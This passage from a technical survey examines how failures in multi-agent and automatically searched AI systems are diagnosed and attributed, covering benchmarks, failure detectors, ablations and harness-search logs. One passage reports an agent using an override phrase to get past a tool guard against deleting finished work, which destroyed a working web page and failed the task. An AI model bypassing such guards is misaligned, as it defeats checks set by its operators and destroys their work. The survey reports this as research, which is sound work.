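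The rule succeeds almost entirely because of the labelling convention. Naagarajan and Streif acknowledge that their labels put the responsible step near the end by construction. On 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step, the best simple rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a random guess, which does well here because the runs are so short. The accuracies of 67% to 96% therefore show how misleading raw accuracy can be, but they don't show that diagnosis is impossible.

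The share of failures with a decisive step also varies widely on other benchmarks. In τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark, it was 63% for retail tasks and 87% for telecom support. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the share depended on how a recoverable run was defined. It was 7.6% if applying the correct repair still had to make the tests pass, and 52.4% if the repair only had to be applicable to the code. A benchmark that requires one decisive step per failure may include many failures that don't have one.

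### Which published gains survive

Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much a method gains over simple rules:

$$L = \text{Acc}(f) - A_{\text{pos}}.$$

Here $\text{Acc}(f)$ is the step accuracy of method $f$, and $A_{\text{pos}}$ is the accuracy of the best rule among always naming the first, middle or last step. The rule is chosen on half of the runs and measured on the other half to avoid rewarding a lucky choice. With this baseline, a method that always names the last step no longer appears skillful.

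They applied this test to published results on the two parts of Who&When. The best simple rule for the CaptainAgent runs is to name the first step, which is right 15.9% of the time. For the Magentic-One runs, the best simple rule is to name the last step, which is right 12.1% of the time. RAFFLES, listed in the table, uses several model calls to evaluate possible faults.

| Method | Runs | Step accuracy | Gain in points | 95% interval | Clear gain? |
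|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | CaptainAgent | 51.6% | 35.7 | 25 to 46 | Yes |
| AgenTracer-8B, with the correct answer | CaptainAgent | 42.9% | 27.0 | 16 to 37 | Yes |
| CORRECT | CaptainAgent | 38.1% | 22.2 | 12 to 33 | Yes |
| AgenTracer-8B, without the answer | CaptainAgent | 37.3% | 21.4 | 11 to 32 | Yes |
| Best original Who&When result | CaptainAgent | 25.4% | 9.5 | −1 to 19 | No |
| CHIEF | Magentic-One | 29.3% | 17.2 | 2 to 31 | Yes |
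| RAFFLES | Magentic-One | 27.6% | 15.5 | 2 to 29 | Yes |
| AgenTracer-8B | Magentic-One | 20.7% | 8.6 | −5 to 21 | No |
| CORRECT | Magentic-One | 17.2% | 5.1 | −7 to 18 | No |
| Best original Who&When result | Magentic-One | 8.6% | −3.4 | −14 to 7 | No |

A "no" in the lower half of the table may just mean that 58 Magentic-One runs were too few to detect a real gain. Always naming the second step is a harder baseline to beat. It is right in 26.0% of the CaptainAgent runs, more than the best original result but well below RAFFLES, AgenTracer-8B and CORRECT.

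The table leaves out EMFA and the frontier models, but their advantage is too large for these rules to explain. EMFA's step accuracy is higher than CHIEF's on both parts of the benchmark. The five frontier models named the right step in 38% to 47% of their 91 runs, compared with about 15% for the best of the three simple rules on each part and about 22% for the best fixed step numbers. So methods have improved since 2025, although the best still miss the labeled step in about half of the runs.

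In Naagarajan and Streif's experiments, language models clearly outperformed simple rules only at finding the first wrong line in math solutions. Qwen2.5-7B found it in 52% of the faulty solutions to grade-school problems, compared with 19% for the best simple rule. On TRAIL, a collection of 143 agent traces averaging about 32 steps, GPT-4o never named the exact labeled step and came within two steps of it 18% of the time. TRAIL's labels are also less definite. Annotators marked more than one error in 81% of the traces, so the step chosen as the correct answer is often one of several candidates. Agent steps are also harder to label than lines of math, which can usually be judged by themselves, because a step may be wrong only in light of what came before or after.

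### Noticing that a run has failed

All of these methods start with a run that someone already knows has failed. After a silent failure, nobody may know. Naagarajan and Streif therefore also tested detectors that learn only from successful runs. Their best single detector records the agent's activations $h_t$ just before each action and measures how far they are from normal:

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h_t-\mu}{\sigma} \right\rVert.$$

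Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the activations in successful runs, and $d$ is the number of entries in $h_t$. The run's score is its highest $z_t$.

Given one failed run and one successful run, this detector ranked the failed one as more suspicious 79% of the time. Ranking by transcript length alone did so 64% of the time, and ranking by number of steps 72%, because failed runs tended to be longer. For failures without even a tool error, the detector's figure was only 62%. Asking Mistral-Small-24B whether each run had failed was useless because it answered "yes" for 99% of them. Whether a polite handover to a human is the right ending or a failure depends on the request, and the transcript alone often doesn't show which it was.

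Even a reasonable detector raises many false alarms when failures are rare. One that combines activations, text and tool errors catches 63% of failures while flagging 10% of successful runs. If 500 of 10,000 runs fail, it flags 316 of those and 950 successful ones, so only a quarter of its alarms are real. If only 100 fail, 6% of its alarms are real. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such scores to decide which runs a person should look at first.

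## Are automatically designed systems harder to diagnose than hand-built ones?

An engineer who builds a system by hand usually knows what each part is for. If the encyclopedia system has a step that checks years, somebody probably added it because answers kept giving figures for the wrong year. If a search added the same step, the record may show only that the score rose afterward. This is the main reason to expect automatically designed systems to be harder to diagnose.

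Automatically designed systems can also be harder to diagnose because some methods build a new team of agents for every task, so nobody gets to know the roles. Code tends to grow during a search, which leaves more places to check for a fault. Someone who has maintained a system for a year learns its recurring faults, such as a browsing agent that gives up too soon, but that knowledge may be useless for the next design a search produces.

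Researchers have measured only parts of this argument. Code grows during some searches, as it did in the household-chores harness, though people's own code also grows as they patch it. Some searches record reasons for their edits, but the reasons are not very informative. In AFlow's record, one successful edit and two failed ones have the same one-line description. The rest of the argument is plausible, but none of these studies timed engineers as they debugged searched and hand-built systems, or tested whether experience with one searched design helps with the next.

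A search can also produce better documentation than AFlow's. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that reads traces of earlier runs and labels each piece of reasoning by what it does, such as checking a suspect's alibi. It merges similar labels and turns the most common ones into small functions. Each function has a name, declared inputs and outputs, and a plain English description, which also serves as the prompt when the function calls a model. That call receives only part of the overall context, so a developer can test the function separately. Every part of the system therefore has a written purpose, although a model may not follow the description it is given.

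### How CaptainAgent builds a team

Most of the evidence on generated systems comes from CaptainAgent, which is designed to assemble teams of agents during a task instead of beforehand (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Adaptive In-conversation Team Building for Language Model Agents*).

CaptainAgent starts by choosing a subtask and listing the roles it needs. For the encyclopedia question, these might be a web researcher and a checker. The software searches a library for the agents and tools whose descriptions are closest in meaning to each role, and a language model picks the most suitable agent. If the model finds none suitable, CaptainAgent creates a new one with a name, a persona and a list of skills, and the software adds it to the library.

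The team then works on the subtask in a separate conversation, where another model call decides who speaks next. The members can't see the main conversation, so they depend on the instructions CaptainAgent gives them. When they finish, another model call summarizes the discussion, looks for unresolved disputes and reports back. CaptainAgent then ends the task, changes the instructions or changes the team.

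This makes the roles hard to keep track of. By the end of the experiments, the library held 541 agents. A generated team can also be partly hand-built, because people wrote the tools and some of the agents. One of the agents CaptainAgent chose most often for GAIA, the benchmark of varied assistant tasks, was a web researcher that Song and colleagues had written by hand. CaptainAgent scored 40.6% on GAIA with the agent and tool libraries and 18.2% with neither, while a hand-built team of three agents designed for GAIA scored 39.4%.

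### Its failures compared with Magentic-One's

Magentic-One has the same five agents on every task. One of them, the Orchestrator, plans the work and decides who acts next, while others browse the web or read files. Who&When contains failures from both systems, so its results might seem to answer the question directly. In the original experiments with GPT-4o, the best step accuracy was 25.5% on CaptainAgent's runs and 8.8% on Magentic-One's. The newer models that Zheng and colleagues tested also did better at naming the step in CaptainAgent's runs, but most of them did better at naming the agent in Magentic-One's. These are their results, in percent:

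| Model | Step, CaptainAgent | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, CaptainAgent | Agent, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51 | 25 | 62 | 57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52 | 36 | 65 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43 | 29 | 57 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46 | 39 | 62 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51 | 36 | 67 | 82 |

With only 63 runs of one system and 28 of the other, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 20 points for any one model. The pattern is fairly consistent across models, but they all read the same runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

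Run length probably explains much of the gap in step accuracy. CaptainAgent's runs average about 9 steps and Magentic-One's about 29. A method that can narrow a failure down to the right third of a run, and then has to guess, will find the step 33% of the time in a 9-step run but only about 10% of the time in a 29-step run. Zhang and colleagues, who built Who&When, found that accuracy also fell with length among Magentic-One's own runs, and was close to zero for runs of 93 to 130 steps. Wang and colleagues cite the same decline, from about 15% for runs of 10 steps to almost nothing near 100.

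Comparing each result with random guessing should remove some of this effect. Zhang and colleagues put the accuracy of random guessing at 19.1% for CaptainAgent's steps and 4.2% for Magentic-One's. Against those baselines, the best GPT-4o results were 1.3 times chance on the generated teams and 2.1 times on the hand-built one, which would reverse the ranking. But 19.1% looks too high for runs of about 9 steps, where a uniform guess would be right about 11% of the time. With an 11% baseline, both results are a little over twice chance.

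The tasks differ as well. CaptainAgent attempted the validation questions from both GAIA and AssistantBench. Magentic-One attempted the AssistantBench questions but only 30 from GAIA, because its long logs were hard to label. The benchmark also includes only failures, so a system that solves the easy questions contributes only its failures on hard ones.

The results for naming the responsible agent give some support to the claim that changing roles make diagnosis harder. WebSurfer, the browsing agent in Magentic-One, caused more of that system's failures than any other agent. All three original prompting methods named WebSurfer most often, even though they usually named the wrong step. An engineer could therefore learn which agent to work on first by adding up many unreliable diagnoses. This is harder with CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each question. But the problem comes from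 changing the team, so it doesn't arise with a workflow found by AFlow, which keeps the same steps for every task.

### A closer comparison

TraceElephant provides a fairer comparison, because both systems worked on GAIA and AssistantBench tasks and the records include everything each agent received. The runs are also closer in length, with an average of 20.5 model calls for CaptainAgent and 29.3 for Magentic-One. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports these results for GPT-4o when it could look up any part of the record and had the correct answer or test results:

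| System | Failed runs | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy | Step accuracy with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaptainAgent | 85 | 67.1% | 30.6% | 32.9% |
| Magentic-One | 91 | 67.0% | 30.8% | 33.0% |
| SWE-Agent | 44 | 63.6% | 29.6% | 34.1% |

SWE-Agent is also hand-built, but it repairs software, so its tasks are quite different. The difference in step accuracy between CaptainAgent and Magentic-One is close to zero, with a margin of error of about 14 points. A very large difference is therefore unlikely for this diagnosing model, but there could still be one large enough to matter to an engineer. Without the correct answers, the model's step accuracy was 24.7% for CaptainAgent and 26.4% for Magentic-One.

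Systems with similar average diagnostic accuracy can be difficult to diagnose in different ways. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* found that decisive steps were spread throughout CaptainAgent's runs, because the system keeps choosing agents and revising its plan. In Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, they were concentrated near the start, where the system plans the work. The researchers also divided the failures into three groups by how early the decisive step came. Diagnostic accuracy on Magentic-One was 8% for the earliest group, 19% for the middle one and 52% for the latest, while accuracy on CaptainAgent varied much less.

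In Magentic-One, which is hand-built, a bad plan may cause no visible trouble until several agents have acted on it. A developer who knows this can check the plan first, but a language model reading the trace tends to miss the bad plan. So a hand-built system can fail in predictable places and still be hard to diagnose from a trace.

Neither benchmark isolates the effect of automatic design, because the systems also differ in their agents, prompts and tools. A more basic problem is that assembling a team for a task isn't the same as searching for a design. Yue and colleagues describe AFlow and ADAS as searches for a reusable template, which the two systems run and score many times. CaptainAgent revises its team when a model call reports a problem, without scoring the team on a set of tasks.

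Whether a person or a program designed a system is therefore a separate matter from whether its structure stays the same:

| | Steps mostly fixed in advance | Team or order of steps chosen during the task |
|---|---|---|
| **People designed it** | The original encyclopedia system | Magentic-One |
| **Software designed it** | Workflows found by AFlow | Teams assembled by CaptainAgent |

The published comparisons cover only the systems in the right-hand column and SWE-Agent. An AFlow workflow could well be easier to diagnose than Magentic-One, since an engineer can compare the same step across hundreds of runs. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, hand-built fixed workflows were generally cheaper and more accurate than agents that planned their own steps with the same tools. On questions about financial reports, the fixed workflow was right 75% of the time, compared with 32% for the self-planning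 agent, and cost about an eighth as much. The self-planning agent was more accurate on some short reasoning puzzles.

### Workflows that people build on platforms

Some hand-built systems are also hard to diagnose. Dify and Coze are platforms where users connect ready-made steps in a visual editor, with little or no programming. *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collects 307 failures from ten workflows on these platforms, including travel planners, research assistants and programs that repair code. Three annotators labeled the step where each failure began and its root cause.

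In one example, a travel assistant produced a plan that didn't fit the user's schedule. The user had to trace the problem back through seven connections between steps. The planning agent had ignored travel time because its prompt never mentioned such constraints, and the repair was a better prompt.

In 32% of the failures, the problem became visible at a different step from the one that caused it. In more than 10%, the error had traveled over 40% of the length of the workflow. Steps that call a language model caused over half of the failures. The most common root causes were gaps in the model's knowledge or reasoning and badly written prompts. Structural faults, such as an unchecked input or a wrong connection between steps, were less common, and platform faults were the least common.

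Automatic diagnosis was only partly successful, even though the software could read the whole workflow along with the trace. A language model that proposed suspect steps found the right one 46.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 65.8% when the software corrected the output of each suspect step, reran the workflow and chose the earliest correction that worked. This method may have an advantage because the annotators used the same idea of a decisive correction to define the labels. The figures are not comparable with those from Who&When, because identifying a step in a known workflow is a different task from identifying one turn in a long conversation.

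Knowing where a failure began was often not enough to explain it. Ma and colleagues asked a language model to name the root cause with different kinds of help:

| Information given to the model | Correct root cause |
|---|---|
| Trace and workflow only | 9.6% |
| Also the step at fault | 22.8% |
| Also a list of possible root causes | 27.4% |
| Both | 45.6% |

These figures are low even though people had laid out the workflows step by step in an editor. The study included no workflows found by automated search, so it can't show whether those are harder to diagnose. It does show that a failure can be hard to explain even when the diagnosing model has the full configuration of a system that people designed.

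However, automatic repairs generally succeeded less often and took more attempts on structural faults than on faults in single agents. Missing input checks were an exception, since adding one is usually simple. If searches that rearrange workflows produce more structural faults than people do, failures in the workflows they build may be harder to repair. Nobody has compared how often structural faults occur in searched and hand-built workflows.

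### Reading the code that a search wrote

The best argument against the claim is that many searches produce programs people can read. Kim and colleagues point out that harness search changes only prompts and code, so people can inspect the rules behind the system's behavior. Singh and colleagues claim that the designs from their grammar are easy to interpret. Two cases from Kim and colleagues' experiments show what reading a design can achieve.

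One is the question about the film *Blow Out*, where the original encyclopedia program never found the article on the producer. The fault is easy to see in the trace because the second query only repeats the question. The improved harness searched for the producer by name instead. It used the same search engine and had the same limits of four model calls, two searches and seven passages per search, so extra searching can't explain the difference. Here, the automated search repaired a fault in a program that people had written.

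The other case is a fault that the search introduced. Kim and colleagues had Meta-Harness develop a single harness for three tasks: diagnosing diseases from symptoms, naming the criminal charges in LawBench's cases, and identifying the ingredients of chemical reactions. The finished harness chose between three prompts by looking at the labels in the examples it was given. In simplified form, the rule was:

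```
if labels are longer than 40 characters on average:
    use the prompt for long labels
else if there are at least 30 different labels:
    use the prompt that lists the possible labels
else:
    use the plain prompt
```

The prompt that lists the possible labels allows several answers separated by semicolons. This suits LawBench, where a case can involve more than one charge. But the rule selects this prompt when there are many short labels, and Banking77, a set of messages from bank customers, also has many short labels, although each message has exactly one correct label. One customer wrote about needing a new card and living in the United States. The harness gave two labels, one for ordering a card and one for the countries where the bank operates, and only the second was correct.

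Kim and colleagues had moved the harness to Banking77 and two other new datasets without any further search, though they gave it labeled examples from each. Compared with a simple prompt containing examples, it solved fewer tasks within 64 attempts on all three:

| Dataset | Change in tasks solved within 64 attempts | Result on a single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| FiNER (labeling figures in financial reports) | −6.0 points | Slightly better |
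| GoEmotions (naming the emotion in a comment) | −8.0 points | Slightly better |
| Banking77 | −11.3 points | No improvement |

On the first two datasets, the small advantage had already disappeared by the second attempt.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the rule explains these results. The rule convincingly explains the wrong answer about the bank card, but a single example can't show how much of the 11-point loss the rule accounts for, and it is little evidence about the other two datasets. It would take little effort to measure the rule's share of that loss by rerunning the harness on Banking77 with a prompt that allows only one label.

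The Banking77 case also supports the argument that a missing purpose makes diagnosis harder. A person who wanted to allow several charges per case would probably have written a rule about whether a case can have several labels. The search produced a rule about the number and length of labels, which worked well enough on the three tasks used to test it. The code shows what the rule does, but the reader has to infer from LawBench why it might be there. Kim and colleagues knew that something had gone wrong on Banking77 before they explained it, and someone reading the harness without that knowledge might have seen nothing suspicious.

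Reading a system becomes less useful for diagnosis as more of its behavior depends on its prompts. When Agrawal and colleagues searched for prompts that would hurt a model's performance, they found that irrelevant facts about honey and the Nile badly hurt its math. Nobody could have predicted the size of that effect from the text alone. Prompts that people write can also have surprising effects, but a search tries many more prompts and keeps whatever scores well.

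### The experiment that would answer the question

A fair test would have engineers and search software build systems for the same tasks, with the same model, tools and computing budget. The systems would all be of the same type, either fixed workflows or systems that plan their own steps. The experimenters would record every input and output in the same format and compare failures from runs of similar length. Engineers who had built none of the systems would then try to repair them.

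The experimenters should mainly measure whether the proposed repairs work in repeated replays and on new tasks, and how long they took to find. Agreement with a labeled step is a weaker measure, since several repairs may be equally good. To test whether missing explanations are the problem, the experimenters could write documentation for half of the searched systems and remove it from half of the hand-built ones. If documented systems are equally easy to repair whether they were searched or hand-built, better record-keeping would solve most of the problem.

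The test would need many designs as well as many failures. Suppose the share of failures that engineers can repair varies between designs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, for reasons unrelated to whether a person or a program built each design. Two designs picked at random would then typically differ by about 14 points, however many failures the experimenters collected from each. With 20 designs of each kind, the margin of error on the average difference would be about 6 points. Who&When has 126 generated teams, but one program assembled them all, and it includes only one hand-built system for comparison.

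Existing data could provide a first estimate. To train AgenTracer-8B, Zhang and colleagues collected runs from three hand-built systems, one partly automated system and two fully automated ones, including AFlow. They report accuracy separately for coding, math and agent tasks, but not by level of automation. Breaking these results down by system would show how well current methods diagnose workflows that a search produced, though the comparison would have to account for differences in tasks and run length.

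## Can a change in performance be traced to a change in the design?

Two versions of a searched system usually differ in more than one way. One round of a search may rewrite a prompt, add a tool and change the rule for stopping. Dozens of such edits may separate the winner from the original design, and the difference in score reflects their combined effect. Comparisons of ready-made harnesses have the same problem. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) runs small models in five harnesses and warns against attributing the difference between any two to a single design decision. The study therefore also switches one family of features on and off in a single harness, including the checks it runs before accepting the model's signal that it has finished, while keeping everything else the same.

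This kind of test is called an *ablation*. It gives a clear answer when the parts of a system contribute independently to its performance, but in these systems the parts often interact.

### Two edits that only help together

Suppose a search makes two edits to the encyclopedia system. The summarizer now returns a short list of labeled fields, such as "place" and "region," instead of a paragraph. The query writer now builds its query from the "region" field. With only the new summaries, the old query writer has less text to work with. With only the new query instructions, it looks for a field that isn't there. These are invented results on 100 tasks:

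| Design | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Old design | 60 |
| New summary format only | 56 |
| New query instructions only | 57 |
| Both edits | 68 |

An ablation that adds one edit at a time to the old design finds that the summary format costs 4 tasks and the query instructions cost 3. It would lead an engineer to reject both. An ablation that removes one edit at a time from the new design finds that the format is worth 11 tasks and the instructions 12, which adds up to 23, although the whole improvement is only 8. Neither ablation contains a mistake. The edits interact, and the size of the interaction is

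$$68 - 56 - 57 + 60 = 15 \text{ tasks}.$$

The Shapley value, which averages each edit's effect over both orders of adding them, assigns 3.5 tasks to the format and 4.5 to the instructions. These figures add up to 8, but they don't show that neither edit helps on its own. A search that tests single edits and keeps only improvements would therefore never find the pair.

Noise makes interactions hard to detect. With one run per task, the interaction in this example has a standard error of about 10 tasks if the four scores are independent, so even an interaction of 15 tasks could be due to chance. Reducing the margin of error to 5 percentage points would take nearly 1,500 runs of each design, or about 6,000 in all. Using the same tasks for all four designs reduces the error somewhat. Nobody tests every combination of edits either, since ten edits have 1,024 possible combinations.

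One search produced mechanisms that did not combine well. In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) had a research agent look for ways to reduce the text used by a coding harness called Pi. The search developed four mechanisms separately and then combined them. On the 51 public tasks of EdgeBench, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Pi scored 44.8. Adding only the mechanism that replaces old tool outputs with short excerpts raised the score to 47.2, but adding all four lowered it to 42.0. The full set still served its purpose, halving the text used and cutting the cost by a third. The 47.2 is probably a little high by chance, because it is the best of the single-mechanism scores. With Claude Opus 5, a different mechanism did best alone.

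Even a careful ablation doesn't explain why a part helps. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* tests 16 variants of a very successful prompt for Web of Lies, a set of logic puzzles. The variants are each of the prompt's eight sections alone and the prompt with each section removed. The study finds that the search had added incorrect instructions that nevertheless improved performance. Someone who knew only that these instructions helped might well assume they were correct.

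### Looking for patterns in past edits

In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) analyzed the logs of prompt searches to see which kinds of edit tended to go with better or worse results. Their main data are 2,095 revisions from MIPROv2 searches across five models and 11 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated every prompt on 12 features, such as how much irrelevant material it contained. Gong and Wen also searched the inserted text for common phrases, such as "make sure to."

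For each feature and type of task, they compared revisions that increased the feature with revisions that didn't:

$$\hat\Delta = \bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0, \qquad \bar Y_t = \frac{\sum_{i\,:\,T_i=t} w_i\,Y_i}{\sum_{i\,:\,T_i=t} w_i}.$$

Here $Y_i$ is the change in accuracy after revision $i$, and $T_i$ is 1 if the revision increased the feature and 0 if it didn't, so $\bar Y_1$ and $\bar Y_0$ are the weighted average changes for the two groups. The weights $w_i$ partly correct for the fact that some prompts were likelier than others to receive the edit, judging by their length, their room for improvement and other measured properties. Of 75 such comparisons, four remained significant after correction for the number of tests:

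| Edit | Type of task | Difference in accuracy change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| More irrelevant material | Sequential reasoning | −6.0 |
| More prompting to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential reasoning | +6.2 |
| Added reminders such as "make sure to" | Math | −10.3 |
| Added demands to be brief or simple | Logic | −8.3 |

Gong and Wen claim only that these are associations. They describe the revisions as bundles of edits, and in 24% of revisions the search inserted both reminders and phrases about reasoning. A search may also add reminders because a prompt is already performing poorly, in which case reminders would be associated with poor results even if they were harmless.

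Some of the four associations are also weaker than they look. Before weighting, the loss from reminders was 27.7 points on one math benchmark and only 1.9 on the other. The finding about irrelevant material conflicts with another result in the same paper. To check GPT-4o's ratings, Gong and Wen used prompt length in words as a stand-in for irrelevant material. On sequential reasoning, revisions that lengthened the prompt did 9.7 points better than the others, and such revisions also did better in a set of 17,708 from TextGrad and GEPA. Length is an imperfect measure of irrelevance, but the check doesn't support the ratings.

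This approach needs no new runs if the logs already exist, and it can suggest which kinds of edit to test. But it can't show which edit mattered in a particular system, or what any edit would do without the others bundled with it.

### Edits that come with predictions

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, built attribution into the search. Their method, AHE, which Wang and colleagues compared with simple retries, divides the harness into seven kinds of component, each in its own files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware, skills, sub-agents and long-term memory. (*Middleware* is code that runs before or after a model call or tool call, and a *skill* is instructions that the agent loads when needed.) The search starts with a harness that has only a tool for running commands, so almost everything in the finished version comes from a recorded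 edit. The software saves each edit separately and can undo it without changing the rest.

The proposer must also write down why it made each edit, which tasks it expects the edit to fix, and which tasks the edit might break. The software compares these predictions with the results of the next round, which needs no extra runs because that round runs every task anyway. The search can then undo edits that did not work.

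Lin, Liu and colleagues ran ten rounds on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench-2, with two runs per task. This took 1,780 runs and about 32 hours. The success rate of GPT-5.4 rose from 69.7% to 77.0% on those same tasks. The predictions held up as follows:

| Prediction | Predicted changes that happened | Actual changes that were predicted | The same two figures for random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would improve | 33.7% | 51.4% | 6.5% and 10.6% |
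| Tasks that would get worse | 11.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% and 5.4% |

In a typical round, the proposer predicted that it would fix about nine tasks. About three of them improved, as did three it hadn't listed. It was much worse at predicting regressions. Over nine rounds, it listed 43 tasks as at risk, but only five of them got worse, while 40 tasks it hadn't listed also got worse.

Lin, Liu and colleagues report that the predicted fixes came true about five times as often as random guesses would, but those guesses cover all 89 tasks, including ones the system already solved every time and so could not improve on. If 30 tasks had room to improve, a random guess among those would be right about 19% of the time. The proposer was right 34% of the time, which is better than guessing by less than a factor of two.

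Chance can also make a prediction come true. If the system solves a task half the time and each round has two runs, its result on that task will improve from one round to the next 31% of the time without any edit. AHE instructs the proposer to concentrate on tasks with mixed results, which are the most likely to change by luck.

Each edit has its own prediction, but all the edits in a round are scored together. For the fifth round, the proposer added a rule to the system prompt against deleting finished work and a guard to the command tool that blocks such deletions. Both edits were predicted to produce the same four fixes, so a success would confirm the pair without showing which edit was responsible.

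The traces can sometimes show which edit changed the result. On one of the four tasks, the agent had to write a program that renders an image. Before the edits, it rendered the image correctly in both runs but then deleted the file while cleaning up. After the edits, it tried to delete the file again, but the guard blocked the command, and both runs succeeded. Evidently the guard prevented the deletion, rather than the prompt rule.

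This repairs how the agent carries out its work, since the model could already produce the right image. According to Kim and colleagues, *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) attributes the gains from harness search to repairs of this kind, which fix recoverable defects in execution. When a repair leaves a visible mark in the trace, as the guard did, an engineer can identify it without extra runs. An edit that slightly changes many decisions, such as a reworded prompt, leaves no single mark in the trace.

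### Edits that repair earlier edits

The guard later contributed to a failure, because the agent could override it by adding a special phrase to a command. In the seventh round, the agent set up a working web page, used the phrase to delete it, and failed the task. By then the overall score had fallen from 75.8% to 73.0%. The proposer kept the guard but removed this use of the override. It also moved the harness's warnings to where the agent was more likely to notice them. The next score was 77.0%, the highest of the search.

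The change to the override does not help without the guard, which was added three rounds earlier, so part of the four-point gain that followed the last two edits belongs to the guard. A simple list of edits and scores would credit the whole gain to those two edits. It would also understate the guard's effect for anyone who judged it by the rounds in which it still had the loophole. Undoing only the guard at the end would not reveal its original effect either, because later edits depend on it.

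Lin, Liu and colleagues did run an ablation of the finished harness, by adding one of its components at a time to the starting harness:

| Added to the starting harness | Success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.7% | |
| Long-term memory | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Tools | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Middleware | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| System prompt | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| The full set | 77.0% | +7.3 |

They conclude that the components interact, because the three gains add up to 11.1 points and the full harness gained only 7.3. But that sum omits the loss from the system prompt, and including it brings the total to 8.8 points, which is close to 7.3. Each of the four single-component scores equals a whole number of tasks out of 89, so each variant probably had only one run per task. The margin of error on each change would then be up to about 11 points. The results are compatible with either a large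 interaction or none.

The paper also concludes that the gain comes from the memory, tools and middleware rather than the system prompt. Adding the prompt alone doesn't establish this, as the two-edit example shows, and Lin, Liu and colleagues say that the prompt's rules depend on the other components. The paper doesn't test the finished harness with the prompt's new rules removed, which would take 178 runs at two per task. Each component is also the product of many edits (the new command tool alone is 1,364 lines long), so even a perfect ablation of components would not show which edits mattered.

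### Choosing the target before writing the edit

Another way to keep edits separate is to decide what each edit may change before writing it. *RobustSGPO* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a team of agents that proposes experiments for improving a recommendation system. Suppose one agent makes a vague claim about the evidence for an idea, but the agent that reviews the idea needs a source and a finding. Without constraints, a language model proposing an edit might just tell the first agent to give more evidence. RobustSGPO first chooses the *scope* of the edit (a pair of agents), the *operation* (making their data fields match) and the *targets* (these two agents). The language model then writes the instructions. The software rejects the result if it changes only one of the two agents or changes a third.

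Zhao and colleagues compare each surviving edit with the current version in three paired replays, using the same tasks and random seeds. If each replay covers all 30 validation tasks, this takes 90 runs of the edited version and another 90 of the current version, unless several candidate edits share the current version's runs. Pairing removes some of the noise that obscures an edit's effect. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which each edit is small, addresses one failure mechanism and has to pass tests on separate tasks before the search keeps it.

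The check on targets shows only that the edit changed what it was supposed to change, not that the change was right. One edit can also run to 120 lines, so it may still combine several changes.

In its main comparison, RobustSGPO picks the type of edit and its targets at random from the feasible ones, so a struggling prompt is no more likely to get one feasible type of edit than another. This removes much of the problem that Gong and Wen faced. One could estimate which types of edit help by averaging the replay results for each type. Zhao and colleagues report how many types the search tried and how often the edits were valid, but not these averages.

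They do report what each part of the method adds. The scores are on a scale from 0 to 5 for held-out tasks, averaged over five searches:

| Controls, each added to those above | After 30 rounds | After 20 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82 | 3.77 |
| Choose the scope, operation and targets in advance | 3.94 | 3.84 |
| Reject edits that miss the targets | 4.04 | 3.99 |
| Use fixed code to add or remove agents | 4.20 | 4.10 |
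| Keep good versions of each type as starting points | 4.30 | 4.14 |

The last control adds 0.10 points at an equal number of rounds but only 0.04 at equal computation, because the search uses some of its computation to maintain its collection. The gain credited to each row of the table also depends on the order of the rows. In the encyclopedia example, if the summary format were added first, it would lose 4 tasks and the query instructions would then gain 12. If the instructions were added first, they would lose 3 and the format would then gain 11. The comparison took 25 searches. Testing all 16 combinations of the four controls would have taken 80, though some combinations make no sense because software can't enforce a target that hasn't been chosen.

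### The model that writes an edit and the model that uses it

The effect of an edit also depends on the model that has to work with it. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, tried to separate the skill of writing good updates from the ability to profit from them. They paired proposers with models that solve the tasks, using seven models in all. If $J(f,H)$ is the success rate of model $f$ in harness $H$, the gain for a pair is

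$$\Delta(f,e) = J\big(f, H^{(f,e)}\big) - J(f,H_0),$$

where $H_0$ is the starting harness and $H^{(f,e)}$ is the harness that proposer $e$ develops from $f$'s runs. They rate a proposer by its average gain over three task-solving models, and a task-solving model by its highest gain over three proposers.

The proposers differed surprisingly little, with at most 3.1 points between the best and worst on each of three benchmarks. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, had the highest average gain on SkillsBench, a set of 86 varied tasks. Lin, Wu and colleagues recommend spending money on the model that does the tasks rather than on the proposer.

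That advice seems too general. On MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, the proposers' average gains ranged from 0.6 to 3.6 points, so the gap between proposers is small mainly because all the gains are small. The scores also include tasks from early in the search, before most of the updates existed. Ursekar and colleagues found much larger differences between proposers that could rewrite a poor harness freely. Lin, Wu and colleagues let their proposers edit only skills on two benchmarks, and skills, prompts and memory on the third.

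The task-solving models differed much more. These are their highest gains on SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs:

| Model | Success rate before | Highest gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 |
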